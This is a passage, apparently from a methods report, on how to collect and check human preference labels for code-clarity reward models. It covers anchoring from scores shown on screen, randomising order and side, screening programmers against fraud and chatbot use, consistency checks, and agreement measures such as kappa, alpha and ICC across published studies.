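*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a paper on reward models in general, labels the answers in preference pairs as good, normal or bad to record whether the preferred answer is good in itself. The labels changed average accuracy on four benchmarks by less than one percentage point, up for the largest model and slightly down for the three smaller ones. Their main benefit is a score with a fixed meaning, which lets a developer set a minimum standard. For code, the equivalent would be to ask programmers whether the preferred version is clear enough to accept into the project.

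Written reasons help show what annotators were judging. Schnappinger and colleagues made comments optional and received 198 for 1,976 ratings. Many comments just summarised the code or the scores. Others pointed to specific problems, such as values written directly into the code, old code left behind in comments, and missing explanations in difficult places. Some raters complained that long copyright notices distracted them, a problem dataset builders can easily fix. Requiring a one-sentence reason on a random sample of pairs would give more even coverage than optional comments. A reason like "this one handles missing dates" shows that the annotator was judging correctness. But people don't always know what influenced them, so an annotator who cites naming may also have been influenced by length.

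### What the screen may show

Information next to the code can shift judgments even when it is meaningless. Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* by showing 43 students three Java methods, each with a made-up score for how hard it was to understand, from 0 (very easy) to 10 (very hard). The score was always 4 for one group and always 8 for the other, and both groups saw the same code. The students worked out what each method returned for five inputs, then rated its difficulty on the same scale.

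The group that saw the 4 gave an average rating of 5.1, and the group that saw the 8 gave 6.9. This 1.8-point difference is almost half the difference between the displayed scores, and is large by the usual standards (1.29 standard deviations). A measure of understanding that combined speed and correct answers averaged 0.37 in both groups, so the fake score changed what students said about the code without any detectable change in how well they understood it. The students had just spent time working through the code, which suggests that careful reading doesn't protect annotators from this effect. The experimenters made the score look credible with an introductory example to show that it worked, so a score that annotators trust less might have a smaller effect.

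Text shown before the code can also influence ratings. In *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions*, Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin (2022) ran an online experiment with 206 students and 50 professionals. Some participants read in the task description that an expert system had rated the code's difficulty 3 out of 10, others read that the rating was 8, and a control group saw no rating. Each participant then rated one of two methods, one easy and one hard. Overall, the hint had a statistically significant effect, but the method's actual difficulty mattered about two and a half times as much.

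For the hard method, the students' median rating was 4 after the easy hint, 5 without a hint and 7 after the hard hint. For the easy method it was 2 in all three groups, so the effect is much less apparent. The experiment found no sign that professionals are less susceptible to the hints than students, but it can't rule out a difference because some groups had very few professionals, in one case only two.

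Both experiments used ratings of single programs. In a side-by-side comparison, a hint about the whole batch would apply to both versions, so its effects might largely cancel out, but the effects of different numbers beside each version wouldn't. If the effect carries over from ratings to comparisons, a 4 next to one version and an 8 next to the other could make two equally clear programs look almost two points apart.

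The screen should therefore show no complexity scores, readability scores or warnings from code-checking tools. Schnappinger and colleagues withheld such metrics because experts might judge a class by its size without reading it.

Annotators also shouldn't see the name of the model that wrote each version. Neither experiment tested names, but a well-known model's name creates an expectation about quality, much as a score does. Labels such as "original" and "improved" should be hidden too, as should other annotators' votes. The instructions need the same care. Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin warn that a time limit, a remark that the study is for novices, or an assurance that the code isn't too difficult could influence ratings.

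Programmers should see only the task, the two versions of the code and enough of the surrounding project to judge them. Feitelson recommends using a programming editor's default indentation and syntax highlighting, which keeps layout from influencing judgments of other qualities. If layout is one of the qualities being studied, each version should keep its own layout.

Each annotator should see the pairs in a different random order. Feitelson notes that a fixed order makes people's answers easier to compare, but mixes the effect of the code with learning, fatigue and dropouts. In Dorn's study, only 2,870 of 5,468 participants rated all 20 of their snippets. In a fixed order, the last snippets would have received about half as many ratings as the first, all from the most persistent people. Dorn randomised the snippets, which spread the missing ratings across the whole set.

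Buse and Weimer showed every annotator the same 100 snippets in the same order. They checked for practice effects and found that the spread of the scores didn't change over the sequence. But if all the annotators had become stricter at the same rate, the averages would have fallen without changing the spread. With only one order, nobody can tell whether such a fall came from stricter annotators or from less readable snippets at the end.

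In comparisons, each version should also appear on a random side. If annotators choose the left-hand version 60% of the time when they see no difference, always putting the rewritten code on the left gives it a lead of 0.41 points from position alone. Random placement reduces the expected lead to zero, and recording the placement lets the dataset builder measure the bias.

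## Finding programmers who can judge, and checking their work

Dataset builders have to find programmers who can judge code clarity well, then check that they keep judging carefully over hundreds of pairs of code samples. A neutral annotation screen doesn't help if the annotator can't read the programming language well or clicks without reading the code.

### What an annotator has to know

Annotators need to know the programming language well, because unfamiliar notation looks unclear. A Java programmer who rarely sees Python, for example, may reject a list comprehension because it takes them longer to read.

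People overstate what they know, especially when a study pays. *Weak Programmers Need Not Apply, LLMs Welcome!* (Ryan, Roedig and Stol, 2026) describes a search for programmers who use Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside the browser. Of 260 people on a recruitment platform who said they used it, only 55 answered seven short programming questions correctly.

Annotators should also have maintained other people's code. Someone who has only written new programs has rarely had to work out what another programmer meant by a name like `d`. Years of experience are a poor measure of this. For *Early Career Developers' Perceptions of Code Understandability* (2023), Esposito, Janes and colleagues recruited 216 Java developers with one to four years of experience from Finnish software companies. They chose juniors because juniors most often have to approach code new to them, and picked people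 whose current job was to extend existing code or fix bugs in it. An application form could ask when the applicant last changed code that someone else wrote, and what made it difficult.

Judging some pairs also requires knowledge of the domain. A programmer who has worked on billing knows whether companies usually treat an invoice due today as late, so they can tell whether the comment about it in `overdue_total` is useful or obvious. Other programmers can still judge the names and the nesting.

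### Students, crowd workers, vendors and maintainers

Students are cheap and easy to reach, and two of the four rating datasets described earlier rely on them. They are suitable judges of code meant for beginners, but few have spent much time maintaining other people's code.

Crowd-work platforms such as Prolific offer many more people, but researchers must verify their skills themselves. Alami, Zahedi and Ernst (2024), in *Are You a Real Software Engineer?*, screened applicants on Prolific for two surveys of software professionals. They judged 436 of 914 applicants to be genuine in the first survey and 480 of 1,000 in the second. Some of the rest had pasted the text of the question into the answer box.

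Ryan and colleagues argue that payment is the main cause of such fraud. In one of their examples, an unpaid online health survey received 73 responses in seven months. After the researchers added a $5 gift card, they received another 2,440 responses in three days and discarded all of them. Ryan and colleagues recommend that researchers who pay invite only developers they know to be real. Few people will judge hundreds of pairs for free, so collecting preference data usually requires payment, and following this recommendation means recruiting through employers, open-source projects and referrals.

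A vendor can recruit the programmers, but the dataset builder then doesn't see everything the vendor tells them. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) hired the code annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* through the company Scale AI and required work experience in software engineering. Scale AI's annotators mostly called one answer "better" than the other, while the ratings from a second vendor, Translated, clustered around no difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trained its annotators, perhaps unintentionally, to give stronger judgments. But Translated handled other languages and probably easier prompts, so the vendors may not be the cause of the difference. Having both vendors rate the same few hundred pairs of answers would show whether they are.

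A project's maintainers know its code and conventions best. But there are few of them, and they are used to its style, so they may find code clear when a newcomer wouldn't. They are the best judges available for a model that will work on one company's code. A general-purpose reward model needs judgments from maintainers of many projects and from programmers seeing the code for the first time. If both groups judge some of the same pairs, the dataset builder can measure how much familiarity affects their judgments.

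### Eighteen confident developers

Professional experience doesn't guarantee good judgment, as Liu and colleagues found when they built CodePrefBench, a benchmark of code preferences. Most of its pairs have a known right answer. Tests show which version is correct, a count of processor instructions shows which is faster, and a security scanner shows which is safer.

Liu and colleagues had 18 developers judge the pairs. Two-thirds had computer science degrees, 95% had programmed for more than two years, and 43% rated their own Python as advanced, while the rest rated theirs as intermediate. Three developers judged each pair, and the majority decided. A pair without a winner counted as half right.

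| Quality | "Very high" confidence | Accuracy of the majority | Pairs without a winner | Accuracy on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 31.8% | 84.9% | 18.8% | 93% |
| Efficiency | 11.3% | 74.9% | 10.6% | 78% |
| Security | 19.2% | 59.7% | 73.9% | 87% |

The last column, which leaves out the half points, shows that the developers were usually right about security when they picked a version. But they called 73.9% of the pairs equally secure. Some of those answers may be defensible, since a scanner can flag code that no attacker could exploit, but the most likely explanation is that the developers didn't notice most of the vulnerabilities.

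The developers weren't aware that they judged security less accurately than efficiency. None reported low confidence on any of the three qualities, and very high confidence was more common for security than for efficiency. Someone who can't recognize a vulnerability sees two programs that look harmless and has no reason to feel unsure. Liu and colleagues conclude that generalist programmers may lack the expertise to judge qualities such as security.

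Confidence is therefore no evidence of competence, and discarding low-confidence labels would have removed none of these. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) describes the same problem in its title. Assertions are statements in a program about what must be true when it runs. About two-thirds of the 86 participants in the paper's controlled experiment were professional developers.

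Such blind spots are harder to find in judgments of clarity because there is no answer key. If annotators don't know that "credit" and "refund" mean different things in a billing system, they may see no real difference between code that uses the right word and code that uses the wrong one. The reward model then learns that the choice of word doesn't matter.

### Questions that only programmers can answer

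The simplest way to screen participants is to ask a few questions that programmers find easy and other people find hard. Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2021) tested 16 such questions in *Designing and Evaluating Screening Questions for Online Surveys with Programmers* and recommended six. Two of the six are about a short function that reverses a string. One asks for the name of its parameter, and the other what it returns. According to Ryan and colleagues, 94% of programmers answered the second question correctly, compared with 7% of non-programmers.

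Suppose half of 100 applicants can program. If 47 programmers and three or four others pass that question, about 7% of those admitted can't program. If all the non-programmers copy a correct answer from a chatbot, all 50 of them pass, and just over half of those admitted can't program.

*Testing Time Limits in Screener Questions for Online Surveys with Programmers* (2022) added time limits to questions that screen out non-programmers, which made screening quicker while keeping it reliable. Serafini, Otto and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT-Resistant Screening Instrument for Identifying Non-Programmers*, then calculated that an applicant could type each of the six questions into ChatGPT and read the answer before the time ran out. They replaced text with pictures of familiar programming concepts and showed applicants each picture for 7 to 15 seconds before the question appeared. In their study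 of 121 people, the set of questions they recommended excluded 99.47% of non-programmers and kept 94.83% of programmers.

Naiakshina, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) report in *Robust Methods for Developer Screening in Rapidly Evolving AI Contexts* that ChatGPT can now solve the static visual questions. They also tested video and audio questions that reveal the key information step by step. Among 74 participants, the audio questions screened out non-programmers, who couldn't find the answers in time using ChatGPT. The static questions worked for only about two years, so a dataset builder should try the audio questions on current chatbots before relying on them.

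Screening questions also turn away real programmers. Ryan and colleagues reexamined 86 people they had excluded from an unpaid survey for failing programming or attention questions. Three researchers read each person's complete answers, and a majority judged 74 of the 86 to be genuine developers. The programming questions used C-like notation, which some Python and SQL developers rarely see. Screening questions for a clarity dataset should use the language of the code that annotators will judge. They should also be easy, because a hard test would leave only strong programmers, who may find dense code clearer than most of its future readers do.

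Other questions can test domain knowledge. *Reading Between the Code Lines* (2026), a study of how programmers' notes about unfinished work can help security analysis, asked applicants three questions about short programs and two about security. The questionnaire took about three minutes. It showed the programs as images to make it harder for applicants to use a chatbot, though images offer less protection now.

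Free-text answers take longer to check but contain more information. Alami and colleagues accepted at most 50 applicants a day so they could read every answer. For a later interview study, they asked applicants to write a small function, explain the differences between kinds of testing, and describe a project they had contributed to. *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) followed a similar procedure. Researchers building a clarity dataset could ask applicants to explain how they would improve a short piece of code.

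### What a trial task can and can't test

People who pass the questions can then judge a small batch of real pairs as a trial. The trial should include some questions with definite answers. For `overdue_total`, one could ask what the function returns if the only invoice is unpaid and due today. The answer is 0, and someone who gets it wrong probably misread the comparison. Another pair could contain a bug that annotators should report.

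These questions test whether someone understands the code, but not whether their taste in code is good or typical. The three experts who gave the Fibonacci pair scores of 5, 1 and 1 had all passed the same qualification test without a mistake. All three could see which version had more comments, but they disagreed about whether that was an improvement.

Grading programmers on matters of taste would make this worse. Suppose 60% of programmers find the early skip in `overdue_total` clearer than the nested version, and the trial marks choosing the nested version as a mistake. Everyone who passes would prefer the early skip, so the dataset would show complete agreement even though programmers split 60 to 40.

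A few pairs with an obvious winner are still useful for catching people who answer without reading. *Context-aware Code Summary Generation* (2024), a study of machine-written descriptions of code, used seven sample questions with clear answers. Four appeared in the instructions, and three were hidden among the real questions. Participants knew how many were hidden, but not which ones. In a clarity dataset, a good hidden question would compare code that uses descriptive names with the same code using single letters. One unexpected answer shouldn't disqualify anyone, because a sensible programmer might have a reason for it, even on an obvious pair.

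The trial should also repeat some pairs later in the batch with the two versions' sides swapped. This check needs no answer key, because it compares each annotator's two judgments of the same pair.

### Checking answers during the work

An annotator who passes the trial may later get tired or bored, so the repeated pairs should continue throughout the work, with the sides swapped on the second showing. Someone who always clicks on the left looks perfectly consistent if a pair returns unchanged, but contradicts themselves every time if the sides are swapped. Someone who clicks at random agrees with their earlier choice about half the time.

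Even careful annotators sometimes contradict themselves. Someone who would choose the same version nine times out of ten gives the same answer twice on 82% of repeated pairs (0.9² + 0.1²). If annotators must match their earlier answer on at least 8 of 10 repeated pairs, about 5% of random clickers pass, but 26% of these careful annotators fail. If they must match on at least 14 of 20, about 6% of random clickers pass and only 5% of the careful annotators fail. Careful people are less consistent on close pairs, so the repeats should be pairs on which the pilot found a clear majority.

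Time per pair can reveal annotators who don't read the code. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* dropped the 18 of 737 answers that took less than 20 seconds; the average answer took 133.5 seconds. No single cutoff suits every dataset, since Liu and colleagues' developers averaged 7.8 minutes per pair and Mokhova and colleagues' pilot averaged about 40 seconds. A sensible minimum is based on a pilot with the same kind of code and accounts for the code's length. It should apply to an annotator's typical time rather than to each answer, because an experienced programmer can reject single-letter names in a few seconds. Slow answers are weaker evidence of not reading, because the annotator may only have taken a break.

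Attention questions, such as "Please select 'a little'", are another common check. Ryan and colleagues report that 1.4% of respondents to their unpaid survey failed the first such question and 3.2% failed the second, while 36% failed a similar question in a survey that offered a chance to win a gift card. But one of their respondents complained of not understanding the question. Hiding pairs with an obvious winner among the real ones tests attention without interrupting the task.

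Statistics on the sequence of answers can reveal mechanical clicking. Mokhova and colleagues calculated several for each annotator, including:

- entropy, which measures how evenly someone uses the answer scale and is zero if they always give the same answer
- the switch rate, which is how often the answer changes from one pair to the next
- the symmetry of the switches, to find people who click left and right at random
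- how often the most common sequence of answers repeats
- the share of answers at the two midpoints, "slightly prefer A" and "slightly prefer B"

They set a cutoff for most of these, such as 80% for the switch rate and 41% for the two midpoints together. The right cutoff depends on the pairs. If most pairs in a batch are close, a careful annotator will often use the midpoints, and a strict cutoff would remove the person who describes the code most accurately. A strange pattern is a good reason to check someone's repeated pairs and written reasons before deciding whether to remove that person.

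### Annotators who ask a chatbot

An annotator can paste both versions of the code into a chatbot and copy its choice. The chatbot passes the attention questions and can write a plausible reason for its choice. The dataset then contains the chatbot's preferences, though the project paid for a programmer's. If several annotators use the same chatbot, their labels agree because they come from the same source, and they share its errors.

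Wang and colleagues let their annotators search the internet but banned tools based on language models, a rule that is hard to enforce. Mokhova and colleagues tested a few annotators by scoring how similar in meaning their written reasons were to those from ChatGPT and Gemini, and also read the reasons. *Engagement in Code Review* used ChatGPT to look for AI-written answers from applicants.

These methods catch careless copying, but they're easy to evade. Ryan and colleagues had the chatbot Claude write a technical answer, then asked for a more casual version. ChatGPT classified the casual version as probably human. Software that detects AI writing can also flag text a person wrote, so a flag shouldn't be the only reason to dismiss someone.

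Announcing the checks may discourage some people. When Alami and colleagues told applicants that they would use AI detection, 197 of 200 submissions qualified, and 30% of the people who started didn't finish. The researchers think many of the dropouts were unqualified people who feared losing their payment. But the tasks were also harder than in the earlier surveys, which could also have led people to drop out.

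The labels may be more informative than the writing. A dataset builder can have several popular chatbots judge the same pairs and check whether any annotator agrees with one of them unusually often. If annotators typically agree with a chatbot on 70% of pairs and one person agrees with it on 98% of 200 pairs, shared taste probably doesn't explain it. Repeating some pairs with the two versions swapped may also help, because some chatbots change their choice when the order changes. In one of Mokhova and colleagues' tests, gpt-5-mini kept its choice after a swap in only 63% of cases, though newer models may be more consistent.

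Talking to annotators is the most reliable check. Of the techniques Ryan and colleagues compared, only video interviews were effective against dishonest people, chatbots and automated responses alike. In one study they describe, researchers interviewed eight developers who had passed screening tests and could use only two of the interviews. Ryan and colleagues consider video calls impractical for surveys, which take minutes. An annotator may work for many hours, so asking them to talk through two unfamiliar pairs in a 15-minute call adds little time.

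### Removing bad annotators without removing minorities

Filtering out annotators who disagree most with the majority, as a measure of quality, removes people who click at random, but it also removes people who read the code differently for good reasons. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators are experienced Python users who prefer comprehensions, and 30 are newer to the language and prefer loops. A rule that drops everyone who disagrees with the majority on most pairs would remove the 30 newer users, even though many of the code's future readers may be like them.

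Removing individual labels has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgments per pair, on a scale from −3 to 3, and kept the three that agreed most. They discarded the pair if those three still differed by more than 2 points. Suppose five annotators answer 2, 2, 2, −2 and −2. The rule keeps the three 2s, so a three-to-two split becomes unanimous. If only three people had judged the pair and answered 2, 2 and −2, the rule would have discarded it.

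Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.897 for the code pairs, where 1 is perfect agreement. They attribute this to the filtering, strict recruitment and quality control. The figure covers only the labels kept after filtering, so programmers in general probably agree less. When Liu and colleagues collected general preferences, they started with 309 tasks and kept only the 145 pairs on which the three annotators' preferences didn't conflict.

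Showing annotators some pairs twice, with the sides swapped the second time, is a fairer way to decide whom to remove than checking agreement with the majority. People who click at random and people with an unusual but real preference both disagree with the majority, but only the random clickers also contradict their own earlier answers. If annotators with an unusual preference answer consistently and give reasons that refer to the code, their labels belong in the dataset. Storing each label with an anonymous identifier and the annotator's experience lets later users examine such groups separately.

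## How much programmers disagree, and why

Even careful, qualified programmers disagree about which code is clearer. Dataset builders need to know how much programmers disagree, because disagreement limits what a reward model can learn. They also need to know why, because better instructions resolve only some disagreements. Readers can learn little about either question from published figures unless they know how researchers calculated them.

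### Four measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items that two annotators label the same way. But if two annotators each decide whether 100 functions are readable, some of their matching labels could be due to chance.

| | Second annotator: readable | Second annotator: unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: readable | 90 | 5 |
| First annotator: unreadable | 5 | 0 |

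They agree on 90% of the functions. But each of them calls 95% of the functions readable. Two people handing out labels blindly at that rate would both say "readable" 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95) and both say "unreadable" another 0.25%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement, $p_o$, exceeds this chance agreement, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.900 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} = -0.05$$

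A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These two annotators never agree that a function is unreadable, so their labels provide no reliable information about unreadable code. If each had called half the functions readable, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) notes that the chance term uses each annotator's own label frequencies, so it allows for one annotator being stricter than the other.

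The same effect occurs in real data. For *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), two researchers sorted 30 items from a study of software repositories. In two of their checks, they agreed on 93.3% of the items. Kappa was 0.714 in one check, where the most common label covered 86.7% of the items, but only 0.474 in the other, where it covered 93.3%. For very lopsided categories, they accepted 90% raw agreement instead of requiring a minimum kappa. The two annotators in the table would also pass under that rule.

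Kappa can be low even when annotators are careful. If nearly every function really is readable, the agreement expected by chance is high, so a few disagreements over close calls can bring kappa down to zero. It is safest to publish the whole table, or at least the label frequencies next to the kappa.

Cohen's kappa compares two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of them, tolerates missing answers and suits labels as well as rating scales, as *Rating Roulette* (2025) explains. Its formula is

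$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is how much annotators differ on the same item and $D_e$ is how much two answers drawn at random from the whole dataset differ. With yes-or-no labels, an alpha of 0.14 means that annotators disagree 86% as often as they would by chance.

The intraclass correlation, which is used for numerical ratings, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the code snippets. The rest comes from the raters. If the snippets' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and individual raters scatter around those averages with a standard deviation of 1 point, the intraclass correlation is 0.16/(0.16 + 1), or about 0.14.

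That figure describes one rater. As with Cronbach's alpha, the average of several raters' scores is more reliable. The intraclass correlation for the average of ten raters is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.1), or 0.62. Researchers report both the single-rater and average forms, sometimes without saying which. *CWF* (2026), a paper on machine-written popular science, specifies that it uses ICC(2,k), the form for the group's average.

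### Did colleagues agree where strangers didn't?

Two studies from 2024 seem to contradict each other. In *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach*, Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues (2024) had 390 programmers judge 120 short Java programs written by ChatGPT. Each programmer saw about seven programs, rated each on 12 aspects such as nesting and naming, and then said whether it was readable. Krippendorff's alpha for the yes-or-no answers was 0.14 overall, 0.04 among beginners, 0.10 among intermediate programmers and 0.16 among advanced ones.

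The same research group then ran the study described earlier, in which ten developers' readability ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.78. All ten worked at JetBrains, and the 30 programs they rated came from the first study's material. Sergeyuk and colleagues suggest that the developers agreed because they had similar backgrounds and worked on a shared codebase.

This depends on whether 0.14 and 0.78 measure the same thing. The alpha of 0.14 describes individual programmers, but the paper on the ten developers doesn't state whether 0.78 describes one developer or the average of all ten. If it describes the average, the formula given earlier for Cronbach's alpha, solved for the correlation between two raters, gives 0.26 for a single developer.

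The 0.78 probably describes the group's average scores, which would make the figure for a single developer 0.26. Each developer's scores would then correlate with the group's average at about 0.58, close to the 0.55 and 0.51 in Buse and Weimer's and Dorn's datasets. If 0.78 described a single developer, that correlation would be about 0.90, far above what anyone else has found for readability.

Each of the 120 programs in the larger study received about 23 votes. With an individual agreement of 0.14, pooling 23 votes gives a reliability of about 0.79. By this estimate, the pooled judgment of the 390 strangers was as reliable as that of the ten colleagues.

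The answer scale could account for much of the remaining gap between agreement of 0.14 and 0.26. The larger study asked for a yes or no, while the ten developers used a five-point scale. Converting bell-shaped ratings to yes or no at the midpoint would lower an agreement of 0.26 to about 0.17. The larger study's answers were also lopsided, with the majority calling 93 programs readable and only 16 unreadable, and no clear majority on 11.

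The choice of programs may also have raised agreement. For interviews in the larger study, the researchers assembled ten sets of three programs, 30 in all, covering every combination of programs that existing readability formulas rated as readable, unreadable or undecided. These may be the 30 programs that the ten developers rated, though the paper doesn't confirm it. If so, they were probably more varied than the full 120. In the earlier example, increasing the spread between snippets from 0.4 to 0.6 points raises the intraclass correlation from 0.14 to 0.26, even though the raters are no more precise.

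Sergeyuk and colleagues offer another explanation, that missing answers lowered the alpha. About 94% of the combinations of programmer and program had no answer. But alpha can be calculated with gaps, and the programs were assigned at random, so the gaps should mainly make the result less precise. The imprecision matters most for the beginners. Only 36 people described themselves that way, giving about two votes per program, so their alpha of 0.04 could easily be off by 0.1.

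The ten developers shared a codebase but varied in experience: two had programmed for one or two years and four for more than ten. In the larger study, grouping people by level barely raised agreement.

The developers in the study by Esposito and colleagues had the opposite combination, as they were all early in their careers but worked at various companies. All of them rated how easy the same 12 Java classes were to understand. For one class, 22 chose "very hard", 23 chose "very easy", and the other 151 were spread over the three answers in between. The published counts imply an intraclass correlation of about 0.23 for one developer, and therefore about 0.75 for an average of ten. That nearly matches the JetBrains figure, even though these developers had no shared codebase. However, the classes ranged from 2 to 130 independent paths through the code, and such large differences make high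 agreement easier to reach.

Agreement can still depend heavily on who the annotators are. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) describes how people looked for arguments with unstated parts. Alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 between batches with the same task and guidelines, mostly because different annotators worked on them. So colleagues may well agree more about code than strangers do, but the two Java studies are weak evidence for this. A fair test would have ten colleagues and ten strangers rate the same programs on the same scale.

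### The Darmstadt dataset

Mokhova and colleagues, at the Technical University of Darmstadt, built their dataset of paired Python solutions after surveying 25 developers about four properties of code. The developers confirmed that all four depend on a project's requirements. Each of the 2,944 pairs contrasts one of these properties:

- commenting, the share of lines that are comments
- modularity, how far the code is divided into functions and modules
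- complexity, in the sense of how quickly running time and memory use grow with the input
- readability, as measured by the formula described earlier

The 73 annotators came from Prolific and had computer science degrees and a background in software engineering. Twenty-seven of them judged about 176 pairs each, and the other 46 judged about 89 each. They marked on the scale from 0 to 5 which version they would most likely choose in their daily work.

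They were also shown on screen how the versions differed, for example that one used minimal commenting and the other extensive commenting. They therefore couldn't have disagreed because some of them overlooked the difference. But someone who read "extensive commenting" above the code may have answered with a general opinion about comments and hardly looked at these particular ones.

Mokhova and colleagues measured disagreement on each pair by averaging the differences between the three annotators' answers. The Fibonacci pair received answers of 5, 1 and 1, so the differences were 4, 4 and 0, which average 2.67.

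| Property | Pairs | Mean disagreement, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Commenting | 765 | 1.93 |
| Modularity | 706 | 1.81 |
| Complexity | 1,030 | 1.67 |
| Readability | 442 | 1.49 |

These numbers need a benchmark. Suppose two people each pick a number from 0 to 5 at random, with every number equally likely. Of the 36 possible combinations, 6 are identical, 10 differ by one point, 8 by two, 6 by three, 4 by four and 2 by five. The average difference is

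$$\frac{10 \cdot 1 + 8 \cdot 2 + 6 \cdot 3 + 4 \cdot 4 + 2 \cdot 5}{36} = \frac{70}{36} = \frac{35}{18} \approx 1.94$$

Two experts' ratings of commenting differed by almost exactly as much as two rolls of a die, and their ratings of readability differed by about a quarter less.

This comparison is only a rough guide, because the benchmark assumes that people use all six answers equally often, and the right chance level depends on how they really use the scale. If the answers on commenting were all 0s and 5s in equal numbers, chance would produce an average difference of 2.5, and the observed 1.93 would mean that annotators agreed noticeably more than chance. Answers near the middle of the scale lower the chance level instead. If people answered at random but chose 2 and 3 26% of the time each, 1 and 4 17% each, and 0 and 5 only 7% each, they would differ by 1.49 points on average, the same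 as the result for readability, with no agreement beyond chance.

Mokhova and colleagues describe the experts' answers as balanced compared with those of language models, most of which favored the extremes, so the benchmark of 1.94 may be about right. They reported no agreement coefficient because they were studying subjective preferences and didn't want to imply that each pair has a correct answer. But alpha doesn't require correct answers, and its chance level is based on the answers people gave. The dataset is public, so anyone can calculate alpha for each property.

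Annotators can agree no more often than chance even when none of them are guessing. For example, half might consistently prefer code with comments and half consistently prefer code without them. To distinguish consistent preferences from guessing, one has to compare repeated judgments by the same person.

### Whether programmers agree with themselves

In *Personalized Code Readability Assessment*, Vitale and colleagues looked for contradictions within one person's ratings. They took 384 pairs of snippets from Buse and Weimer's dataset and 384 from Scalabrino and colleagues' dataset, each with the two scores given by one randomly chosen annotator. Two researchers judged whether any visible difference between the snippets could explain the scores, even if they disagreed with the reason, and a third decided when the two differed. They found no explanation for 121 of the Buse and Weimer pairs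 (32%) and 90 of the Scalabrino pairs (23%).

In one of these cases, a developer rated one fragment of Java as neutral (3) and a similar one as readable (4). The contradiction is mild, because someone whose opinion lies between 3 and 4 has to choose one and may choose differently the next time.

The percentages could be wrong in either direction. An annotator may have had a reason the researchers didn't think of, such as knowing the library a snippet uses. But two snippets nearly always differ in some way, so the researchers could often find an explanation for scores that were arbitrary. Asking people to rate the same snippet again avoids both problems.

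Researchers have had people rate other kinds of material twice. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six annotators judged some of the same images again after five months. Their new scores correlated at 0.788 with their old ones, compared with 0.673 between different people. Taken at face value, this means that people's inconsistency with themselves accounts for about two-thirds of the shortfall from perfect agreement between two people. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two machine-written answers were. They agreed only modestly on similarity of meaning, with an alpha of 0.329, but when they saw a pair again after a long delay, in reverse order, they mostly repeated their earlier ratings.

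The share of disagreement that comes from inconsistency rather than stable opinion therefore varies with the task. The repeated pairs that catch careless annotators can also measure this share for judgments of code clarity, if the repeats come late enough that annotators don't remember their first answer.

If opinions are stable, a model should be able to predict them for each person, and Vitale and colleagues also tried this. They reduced the ratings to unreadable, neutral and readable. An ideal model that gives every snippet its most common label would match an individual's label 64% of the time on Scalabrino and colleagues' data and 47% of the time on Buse and Weimer's. No model that gives one answer per snippet can match individuals' labels more often than this.

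In one attempt to improve predictions, researchers showed GPT-4o three snippets with a developer's own labels and asked it to predict that developer's other labels. On Scalabrino and colleagues' data, it reached an F1 score of 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false alarms and misses. An older model, which used measured features of the code and had learned only from other people's ratings, reached 0.39. Choosing the three snippets that developers disagreed about most didn't help GPT-4o.

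This is weak evidence that personal taste is unpredictable. GPT-4o scored 0.35 without any examples, so the three examples may have helped slightly. The model was also not given the other developers' ratings. Three examples are very few, too. Vitale and colleagues chose that number because they thought most developers would be willing to rate three snippets, but a paid annotator rates hundreds.

### Telling the causes apart

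Annotators may disagree because some are careless, because they understand the question differently, imagine different circumstances or have different tastes, or because the two versions are equally clear. Reading the disputed pairs may not be enough to tell which of these reasons applies.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets of general chatbot answers, where annotators had conflicting preferences on 39% and 24% of the pairs. They attributed 38% of the conflicts in one dataset and 44% in the other at least partly to how long or detailed the answers were. Tasks that were open to interpretation played a part in 20% and 22%. They concluded that most conflicts come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. But they inferred the causes from the answers, so a conflict over two answers of very different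 lengths could be attributed to length even if one annotator chose without reading. Experiments can separate the causes more reliably.

The most direct test for carelessness is to show programmers two identical pieces of code, since anyone who strongly prefers one isn't reading them. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* did this with identical answers. It also helps to ask the same people a second question about the same material. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), three experts judged answers to questions about code repositories, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.837 for correctness but 0.324 for clarity. Careless experts would have disagreed about both, so the low figure must have another cause. One possibility is that nearly all the answers were clear, because alpha can be low when ratings barely vary, even if the experts rarely disagree.

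To test whether annotators understand the question differently, the dataset builder can vary its wording at random. Suppose one group splits 50 to 50 on which version of `overdue_total` is "clearer". The builder asks a second group which version is easier to read and a third which is easier to change correctly. If the second group favors the version with the early skip 80 to 20 and the third favors the other version 80 to 20, the word "clearer" caused the disagreement.

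Annotators' written reasons can also reveal this problem. In one Darmstadt pair, meant to contrast a slow and a fast way of finding the longest sequence two strings share, an expert slightly preferred the slow version because its comments were more precise. A list of criteria may not be enough to prevent this. The 390 programmers rated the same 12 aspects before judging readability and still reached an alpha of only 0.14, perhaps because each weighed the aspects differently.

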